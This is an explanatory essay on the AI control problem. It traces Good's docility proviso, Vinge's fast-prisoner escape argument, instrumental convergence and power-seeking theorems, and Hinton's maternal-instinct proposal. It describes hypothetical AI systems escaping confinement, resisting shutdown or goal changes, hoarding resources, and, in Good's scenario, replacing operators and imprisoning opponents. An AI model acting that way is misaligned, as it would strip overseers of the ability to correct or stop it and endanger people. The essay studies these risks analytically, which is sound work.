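# Can a Superintelligence Be Controlled at All? Good's Condition and the Case That It Cannot Be Met

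## What did Good say, and what does it mean to control a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity. People have asked whether they could control one for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing imagined machines that outthink us and wondered where that would leave us. He thought that even if people stayed in control, perhaps by cutting the power when it mattered, our species would feel "greatly humbled".

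The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known statement of the problem fourteen years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is Good's condition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would not be our tool. Others have since tried to prove that control is impossible.

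Good (1916–2009) broke German naval ciphers with Turing at Bletchley Park and from 1967 worked at Virginia Tech. He told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that the 1965 paper was prompted by the Perceptron, an early neural network he had assessed for IBM, and by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb.

### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument takes three sentences and begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short of this, and so does a machine that merely matches a gifted person at everything. Bostrom describes much the same machine in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* under the newer name of superintelligence, with "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans". Good's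 "all" is a little stricter than Bostrom's "practically every", but the difference matters little here because the next step of the argument needs only one activity, the design of machines.

Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer. Good goes straight from this to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design better and better machines. Spelled out, the argument starts with people working at the limit of their skill, who build a machine, M1. M1 is the best machine they can design, but it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a better machine, M2. M2 is a better designer than M1, and the argument repeats.

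The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's step into an explicit premise. According to a summary of Chalmers's *The Singularity*, the process is likely to start because builders will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend. Machine learning looks like such a method. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be, though machines made that way might soon find a method that can be extended. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the idea in a 1949 lecture, which lukeprog (2012) excerpts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI. Von Neumann thought that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above that size the process can become "explosive".

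Good says that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is too strong. Each machine may improve on the last without the improvements adding up to much. Suppose M2 is better than M1 by some amount d, on some scale, and each later gain is r times the gain before it. After n redesigns the total gain is d(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹). If r is 1/2, the total never reaches 2d, but if r is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Good's definition doesn't specify r or how long each redesign takes. He seems to have known that the matter was open, because in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence and thought it "odds on", perhaps rightly, that there was none.

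Good also mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This does not worry him, because the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. An intelligence explosion may well still happen that way, but the problem of control remains. A machine that can refuse to design its replacement can presumably also refuse to advise us on how to restrain it.

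The problem of control would remain even if the intelligence explosion never came. A single superintelligence that never changed after it was built would still outthink its makers. The explosion adds speed and successors, which are more capable machines designed by the earlier ones. Good wrote of the principles behind those successors, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The last invention and its condition

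Good claims that people would no longer *need* to invent things after the first ultraintelligent machine, because machines would do it better, though people could still choose to. His proviso is that the machine tells us how to keep it under control. If it will not, people must make at least one more invention themselves, a method of control, while the machine is already running.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat goes further in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. He reads Good as believing that people would not know how to control the machine, so it would have to tell them. Good's wording allows this reading but does not require it, since he never rules out that engineers might find a method beforehand. Still, the arrangement is strange on any reading, because the machine itself would be the expert on how to restrain it.

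The rest of the 1965 paper makes the proviso look more important, and also more isolated. Good opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He then suggests that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes, which an economist had put at £100,000 million or more. He doubts that anyone would invest more than a millikeynes, or £100 million. On those figures, the investment would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

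But Good adds, in passing, that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. The easy calculation then fails, because if the bad outcome would be as bad as the good one would be good, the expected value is positive only when the good outcome is more likely. A one-in-a-billion chance of success is no longer enough. Good does not connect the uncertain sign with the proviso, but it is hard to see what else in the paper could settle it, since a machine worth a megakeynes under human direction may have a large negative value without it.

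Good explains how to teach the machine, but not how to make it docile. He says the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would need to be good with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and so that it could later teach the instructor. Good brings in reinforcement to explain how the machine could learn what words mean. He does not discuss whether the same rewards and punishments would also make it willing to explain how to keep it under control.

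In his conclusions, Good leaves out the proviso about docility. He thinks it more probable than not that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he again calls it the last invention that people need to make, because of the intelligence explosion. Perhaps he omitted the proviso only for brevity. Barrat fairly complains that people who quote the famous passage tend to leave out its final clause, as Good himself did when he restated the claim.

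### How Good's view changed

Good had already described the explosion six years earlier, with a different safeguard, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report to IBM that grew out of a December 1958 lecture. (Barrat dates IBM's request to 1960, which must be a slip.) Good predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, an "explosion" would follow and nobody would have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, so he thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He expected little warning, because no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a critical size, and soon afterwards there would be a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen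 the transition and give people time to adapt.

In the 1962 essay, Good describes the machines as oracles. If properly "motivated", they could offer useful political and economic advice, and would have to do so to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they had caused. Some people objected that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. Good answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one oracle, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978.

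Good's tone is playful, and his politics are not quite consistent. He supposed that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to merge. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government. But the machines would then have made the most important decision in the story, and it is unclear what the United Nations would have left to control.

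In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he explained why cutting the power "is not as simple as that". The machine could recommend who its operators should be, and suggest paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, and later have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. All but the last few steps would look like sensible management. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

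In 1982, writing about how to design an ethical machine, Good observed that philosophers had failed to settle the relevant questions in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it those questions. His 1965 proviso had similarly relied on the machine to tell us how to control it.

Good reversed his view in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He supplied a biography of himself, in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. Good recalls the opening line about survival, attributes it to the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He explains that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and adds that we are lemmings. These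 few lines in an unpublished document plainly show that he changed his mind, but they offer no argument beyond the clause about competition, which is too little to build a theory on.

### Docile, controlled, aligned

Good writes interchangeably about a machine that serves us, a machine that advises us and a machine that we can switch off. A machine can be one of these without being all three, so it helps to have a word for each.

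A machine is docile if it is willing to answer truthfully and accept direction at the time it is asked, though it may not stay docile. Control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct or stop a machine, whatever it would otherwise do. An aligned machine has aims that fit what humans want, so it acts well even where nobody can compel it.

Suppose a machine runs a country's electricity grid. It shares the public's values and keeps the hospitals supplied, but the system depends on it so heavily that no engineer could overrule it or shut it down. This machine is aligned, but nobody controls it. If the public decided to close its nuclear plants, the machine might well comply, but only because its own goals favored doing so. Suppose instead that the machine, left to itself, would black out poor districts to save money. Engineers see every order before it takes effect and can cancel it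 or disconnect the machine, which has no way to stop them. The engineers control this machine even though it is badly misaligned. In either case, the machine might be docile at first, answering every question honestly, and become evasive after an upgrade.

Obedience is therefore weak evidence of control. A machine might carry out every instruction for ten years because the instructions happened to fit its goals, and the engineers would learn whether they controlled it only when an instruction conflicted with those goals.

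Under these definitions, Good's 1959 advice is a call for alignment. His 1965 proviso is a plan to get control through docility. While the machine is still willing to answer, people ask it how to keep it under control later, when it may no longer be willing. In 1970 Good no longer trusted the simplest form of control and relied on the machine's motives instead.

### What "impossible in principle" could mean

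Good's condition can fail even if the machine is completely docile. If someone asks the machine how to keep it under control and no method exists, the truthful answer is that there is none. So it matters whether control is merely difficult or impossible in principle, and people who call it impossible in principle can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the task contradicts itself, like finding the largest whole number, so that no amount of skill would help. One can define a superintelligence so that controlling it is contradictory, for instance as a machine that can escape any restraint, but then the contradiction comes from the definition alone. Good's definition mentions only intellectual superiority, and there is no obvious contradiction in a machine that thinks far better than its operators but that they can still switch off. Talking to Banks about paradoxes, Good distinguished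 essential contradictions from apparent ones that one can resolve in an interesting way. His example of the essential kind was Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which Russell could escape only by changing the definition of a set. Anyone who finds a contradiction in the idea of control should check whether a reasonable change of definition would remove it.

A different claim is that the problem is not computable, meaning that the task is well defined but no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints a single word and ends. Because these results only rule out methods that work in every case, an argument that control is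 impossible must also show that controlling a machine requires such a method, and people who can choose which machine to build may not need one.

Or the claim may be that the nature of intelligence puts control beyond any human project. A controllable superintelligence might involve no contradiction, and a design for one might exist, but no group of people could ever find it, recognise it or keep the controls in force, perhaps because whoever thinks far better will always find a way around whoever thinks worse. Good's story about the operators fits this claim, but it covers only one restraint, the power switch, and a machine that already has a say in choosing its own staff. To prove a general impossibility, one would need to show that every restraint would fail in the same way, including those that people put in place before the machine can recommend anything. This is probably the version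 that most pessimists have in mind, and it is much harder to state precisely than the other two.

Good's own pessimism in 1998 was different from all of these because he blamed international competition. Rivalry could easily make control hopeless in practice if each country builds its machine before anyone knows how to restrain it. A treaty or a slower race would change those prospects, but neither would help if control were logically impossible.

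## Why might a far more intelligent machine not serve as a tool?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted Good's passage about the last invention. He thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

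A good tool is reliably instrumental, meaning it serves its user's goals in every circumstance. A machine that followed orders except when they threatened its own plans would not meet this standard, however rare the exceptions were.

Vinge does not set out his argument in steps. The sentence about tools stands alone, and he discusses safeguards only later, in reply to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Drexler had proposed to hold superhuman machines in check with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Put together, the two passages give roughly this argument:

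1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass humans about as far as humans surpass rabbits, robins and chimpanzees.
2. Humans are not the tools of those animals.
3. A being that surpasses another by so much will not be the other's tool unless something makes it so.
4. Physical confinement would not make the machine a tool, because it would find a way out.
5. Built-in rules would not do it either, because rules strict enough to be safe would weaken the machine, and competition would favor machines without them.
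6. Nothing else would make the machine a tool.
7. So the machine would not be humankind's tool.

Humans are clearly not the tools of rabbits, but how much that comparison can prove about machines is a separate question. Vinge argues for his claims about confinement and rules, but he assumes that the gap in intelligence would be as wide as the one between humans and rabbits, that a gap that wide rules out service by default, and that no other safeguard would work. The last assumption is the easiest to attack, because a machine might want to serve.

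### The fast prisoner

Vinge argues against confinement by asking us to imagine being locked in our house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. Over a period of years, he says, we could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set us free.

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, it has about 114 years to think for every hour that passes for them. If they leave for a 48-hour weekend, it has almost 5,500 years before they return.

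The prisoner's speed is also a handicap, because the prisoner has to wait for everyone else. If a master spends one minute reading a message, nearly two years pass in the house before a reply can come. The prisoner can polish each message for centuries but learns very slowly how people respond. The masters could also let out only one short message a week and have several people study it separately. Vinge does not consider such arrangements, and his story does not show that they would all fail.

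The story is persuasive mainly because the masters keep the prisoner for its advice. The advice is useful to them only if they sometimes act on it, and whenever they do, the prisoner affects the world outside. They could remove this risk by ignoring everything it says, but then they would have no reason to keep it. Good's condition makes the risk worse, because the masters would then be taking the prisoner's advice on how to confine it.

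Vinge concludes that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", which is a weaker claim than that it is impossible in principle. Even the weaker claim assumes that the machine would want to escape, and he never argues for that. We readily suppose it would because we would want to get out of the house ourselves.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for the prisoner's kind of superiority, which is to think as a human does, only much faster. He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though if it ran a million times faster than a human mind, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

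Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge finds it hard to say precisely what this would be like, so he imagines a dog whose thinking has been sped up enormously and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The answer is presumably no, although he adds that it might be different if someone had first cleverly rewired the dog's mind. He thinks that most speculation about superintelligence is about the weak form, and that we would make better guesses by thinking about the strong one.

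Vinge's best argument, the one against confinement, uses only weak superhumanity, meaning a mind like a human's but faster. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since if a merely faster human could escape, a superior kind of mind probably could too. But his best-known sentence, which compares us to rabbits, needs strong superhumanity, because speed is not the main difference between rabbits and us.

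The dog also shows that speed alone is not enough to escape. The prisoner in the house succeeds because it already understands people as well as a person does. A very fast mind that did not understand people might be no better than the very fast dog at persuading its jailers. That limit offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, since understanding people is surely one of the activities in which it would surpass us.

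### Rules, competition and the willing slave

Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws governing the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge answers that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that people, because they compete, would develop the more dangerous machines. He thinks banning such machines would fail too, because their military and economic advantages are so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got the machines first.

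This is an argument about incentives. It gives no reason to think that a machine with safe rules is impossible or even hard to build. If every builder adopted the same rules, the pressure to drop them would go away.

The argument also has a gap. Suppose that a machine with safe rules would earn its owner $80 million a year and a machine without them $100 million. A company that keeps the rules would then fall behind one that drops them. But the owner earns the higher figure only if the unrestricted machine works for its owner, which Vinge denies. If the machine is nobody's tool, its owner may get nothing from it, or something much worse. Competition therefore favors the dangerous machine only while builders doubt the danger or expect to profit before it arrives. That seems realistic enough, but it makes the argument depend on what builders believe rather than on the nature of intelligence.

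Vinge then calls Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagines a "willing slave" with a thousand times our abilities in every way, which could grant our every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He wonders what a "safe" wish would be but does not suggest that the idea contradicts itself. So he grants that a superintelligence that serves us is conceivable, and he never shows that building one is impossible.

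In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly different version of the essay, Vinge (1993) describes the best future he can imagine, in which humans enhance their own minds and become their own successors. Those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", but they would have no real control. Yet he also suspects that a creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from predators, as we are, so his argument leaves open the possibility that such a machine would treat us well.

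### Any goal with any intelligence

Vinge does not explain why a machine's aims would conflict with ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses that later writers have used to explain this.

The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely good at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

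Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might still pursue a goal as pointless as counting sand. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still plan his week with perfect skill. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might be a superb planner without being able to understand them.

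So we cannot expect a machine to become kind merely by becoming clever, which helps Vinge's case. But the orthogonality thesis also contradicts the strongest version of that case, which is that great intelligence by itself makes a machine unfit to serve. If a superintelligence can have almost any final goal, it can have the goal of serving human beings, which Good recommended in 1959. Bostrom accepts this, and says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare or any other complex purpose its designers choose.

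How likely a goal is, and how easy it would be to build in, are separate questions. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to make a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one that shares our goals.

### Similar means to different goals

The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom prefers to avoid the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as fill in their tax returns, without having a drive to do it. He lists five such means: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology,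 and acquiring resources.

The machine that calculates pi has reason to pursue all five. If its operators switch it off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. If they give it a new goal, such as forecasting the weather, it will work on that instead of pi, so it has a reason to prevent that too. It would calculate more digits with better algorithms and better chips, and more still with more energy and raw materials. Because pi has no last digit, it will never have enough energy or materials. Human beings are a problem for this machine because they can switch it off and are using resources that it could use.

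A modest goal may not limit what a machine does. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them in case it made a mistake, then build better equipment to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom points out that the machine will keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as doing so has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

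The pi machine will cooperate with people as long as cooperation produces the most digits, which may be for decades. But Bostrom warns that it would turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them, so people could not rely on it as a tool even while it was useful.

Even a machine whose final goal is to serve has some of these reasons. A household robot whose only goal is to look after a family cannot do so while switched off, so it may resist shutdown. Its designers would also have to make it willing to accept correction, which is a separate problem.

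Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than some who cite it do. An agent might, for instance, change its own goals to win the trust of others, or find that resources take more effort to acquire than they are worth. He also says that rivals with similar powers would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet understands well.

### From useful to likely

Resources can be useful to a machine without the machine pursuing them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow complains that Bostrom assumes without argument that a machine will pursue whatever is useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology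 first, because that would delay the milk.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even if many machines would pursue power, they might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a machine would pursue that much power, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

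*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt at a proof. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a value to each state, represents the agent's goal. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state forever and can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

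Turner and colleagues then ask what the best course of action is for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can end up in room A, in room B or shut down, and that these outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is best in only two of the six possible orders. With a thousand possible outcomes, it would be best in one order out of a thousand. The general theorem is that, among the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least as many as accepting it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

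The theorem is sound, but it is far from a prediction about real machines. It applies to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower others, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. The optimal action also does not always lead to greater power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second is twice as likely to be optimal.

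Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but, say, count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this is right, and we can make machines safe by offering them Dreamland, or a clever machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what machines will do about shutdown.

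I think the objection succeeds against the counting argument but not against the argument about the pi machine. That machine avoids shutdown because it cannot calculate once it is shut down, and it cannot calculate in Dreamland either. The argument about its behavior does not depend on the number of states.

Thorstad also argues that real machines do not get their values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this preference is not just luck. The values of a machine that has learned from human examples may not be just luck either. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such a model would not misunderstand the request, but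 weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because if the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine can understand our moral reasons perfectly well and not care about them.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's desires are random, and works out how it would choose. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that when there are more options or later choices to consider, the machine tends to favor options that leave less to chance and options that keep more choices open. In many cases, it also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. Today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favorite, so it will probably wait.

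These biases do not amount to a desire for survival. Gallow describes a game in which the machine can stop and certainly live, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing offers more possible choices later, so a machine with random desires would tend to play. He concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is "mostly false". But his model lets the machine care about anything, including playing roulette for its own sake. People are unlikely to build machines with such desires on purpose, and Bostrom's argument is more convincing for machines with a long-term project, such as calculating pi.

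Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. That may well be right, but a machine that still has its goal today, and is deciding whether to let people change it tomorrow, can see that the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

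### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and with what probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, and almost certain to choose it if it extends the agent's range in every direction. Survival usually gives an agent more power, since a surviving agent can generally get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information usually gives it more power too, by a theorem of Good's.

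But many positions cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the other three a one-in-three chance. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two and leaves the other three at one in six each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will choose the first position, while an agent that wants only to reach one outcome will choose the second. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we cannot say which position gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

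This difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With nearly any goal, it would do best to take that chance, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required giving up too much. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should worry us. He does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and he leaves open that we might give them goals that make their power harmless.

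*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It argues from premises about a machine's persistence that people's ability to override the machine is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. But it concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what a machine will do, since the machine might have some reason to escape human control and a much stronger reason not to.

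The strength of this reason may depend on whether the machine has rivals. Vinge's argument about rules requires several competing builders, and so perhaps several powerful machines, none of which can expect to dominate the rest. Tarsney thinks we could learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about machines in such a world, but much more about a single machine far ahead of everyone, including its makers. Vinge could use both arguments if the competition ended with one such machine, but he would need to explain why it would end that way.

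## Does our relation to animals show that we could not control a superintelligence?

Vinge's remark about rabbits, robins and chimpanzees belongs to a family of arguments from our own treatment of animals. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Humans dominate the other animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. So a being that is much more intelligent than others will dominate them.
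4. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than humans.
5. So it would dominate humans, and they could not control it.

The best-known form of this argument is the "gorilla problem", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines far more intelligent than themselves. Russell does not think the problem is hopeless, and he spends much of his book proposing machines that defer to people.

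*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) raises the gorilla problem only for a machine that also has a goal almost everyone would reject and that prevents people from changing its goal or shutting it down. These are large additions to the basic argument, which relies on intelligence alone.

### Makers, aims and power

Step 3 generalizes from a single species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument suggestive but "far from airtight", and points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans have also failed to control some animals, such as the rats that cities have been trying to get rid of for centuries. But rats do not control humans, so this example gives little support to the hope that humans could direct a superintelligence.

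A more important difference, as Carlsmith says, is that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer our evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces intelligent machines. They can choose what to reward, test a machine before connecting it to anything, and decide not to build it. This weakens the conclusion, because we cannot infer from other apes' lack of control over us what they could have achieved as our designers. How much it weakens the conclusion depends on whether machines end up with the drives their designers intend. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" in this respect.

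Another difference is that gorillas could not tell us what they wanted, while people can tell a machine in great detail. This matters less than it seems, because stating a wish helps only if the listener cares about it or has to respect it. Humans already know quite well what many animals want. A farmer knows that a hen would like to leave her cage, but keeps her there because the eggs are cheaper that way.

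Our ancestors also had aims of their own, since they wanted land, meat and timber, while a machine might have only the aims its makers gave it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports a related objection from the science writer Michael Shermer, who thinks most prophecies of doom rest on a false analogy between humans, who have emotions, and computers, which do not. The survey replies that a mind built differently from ours would be harder to predict and so more worrying. In any case, people clear forests without hating the gorillas that live there, and the machine that calculates pi would take our resources without any feelings about us. A machine whose aims came only from its makers would still conflict with us unless those aims left room for ours.

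Power also depends on more than intelligence. Carlsmith remarks that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it had brains much like ours but no control over the fate of gorillas. It first had to develop culture and tools and grow in number. A new superintelligence would start without factories or an army, and people would have both. That would give people an advantage, but perhaps a short one. The machine could learn from the culture we have already accumulated, and Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could form groups and invent technology too. The difference is therefore better evidence that we would lose control later than that we would keep it, although the delay could matter a great deal if people used it well.

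The comparison with animals is therefore fairly good evidence about a superintelligence whose aims nobody had shaped, but poor evidence about one whose makers had shaped its aims successfully.

### When the less intelligent party steers

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it can direct an ant. An infected ant bites down on a leaf high in a tree and dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body and infects other ants. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) discusses the case as a possible objection to an attempted proof that control is impossible. Rudnick cites a 2017 study by Fredericksen and colleagues, who found the fungus in the ant's muscles but not in its brain. The fungus seems to move the ant without changing what the ant wants.

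This control is narrow, and it is plainly exploitation. The fungus uses each ant once and cannot correct the ant's behavior if it goes wrong. Natural selection found the method by trying countless variants on countless ants. Engineers might try to control a superintelligence's actions as the fungus controls an ant's muscles, for instance by running every motor and network connection through their own switches. But they could not risk countless failures. The superintelligence would also know about the switches and could plan around them, whereas an ant knows nothing about the fungus.

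Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, prefers the example of a mother and her baby. He said that a baby controlling its mother is our one example of a weaker mind in charge of a stronger one (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that keeping machines submissive would not work, because they would be much smarter than us and might control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He proposed that developers instead give them "maternal instincts", but admitted that he did not know how to do this.

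A crying baby can get its mother out of bed. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that a great deal of evolution went into this, and that a mother cannot bear the sound. But she decides what to do once she is up. The baby cannot refuse a vaccination or send her away, so it has no lasting ability to direct, correct or stop her. It has her care instead, but it did not create her disposition to care. Evolution did that over millions of years, and developers would have to do the same for a superintelligence on purpose and fairly quickly.

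Hinton's remarks support this reading. TechCentral.ie reports that he would rather have AI mothers than AI assistants, because people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from us "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). So he is proposing alignment as a substitute for control, although he first presented the baby as in charge.

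Hinton expects the disposition to last because most such machines "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", since they would not want us to die (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This applies Bostrom's point about keeping one's final goals. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to it. But the argument works only if the machine cares about us in the right way to begin with, and "most" allows for exceptions, even one of which might do terrible damage. By October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, Hinton himself was asking whether a protective disposition could survive in a system able to change its own code.

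Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried something similar on a very small scale, with the machine as the child. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in a simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. The child must bring the water within two steps, although it earns a reward for continuing its own task. The child learns from the mother how acceptable each action is for the person affected. A veto blocks actions that score too low whenever a better one is available, however large the reward. In an experiment that added speech, networks protected this way said nothing harmful in 270 episodes and caused no avoidable harm in 486.

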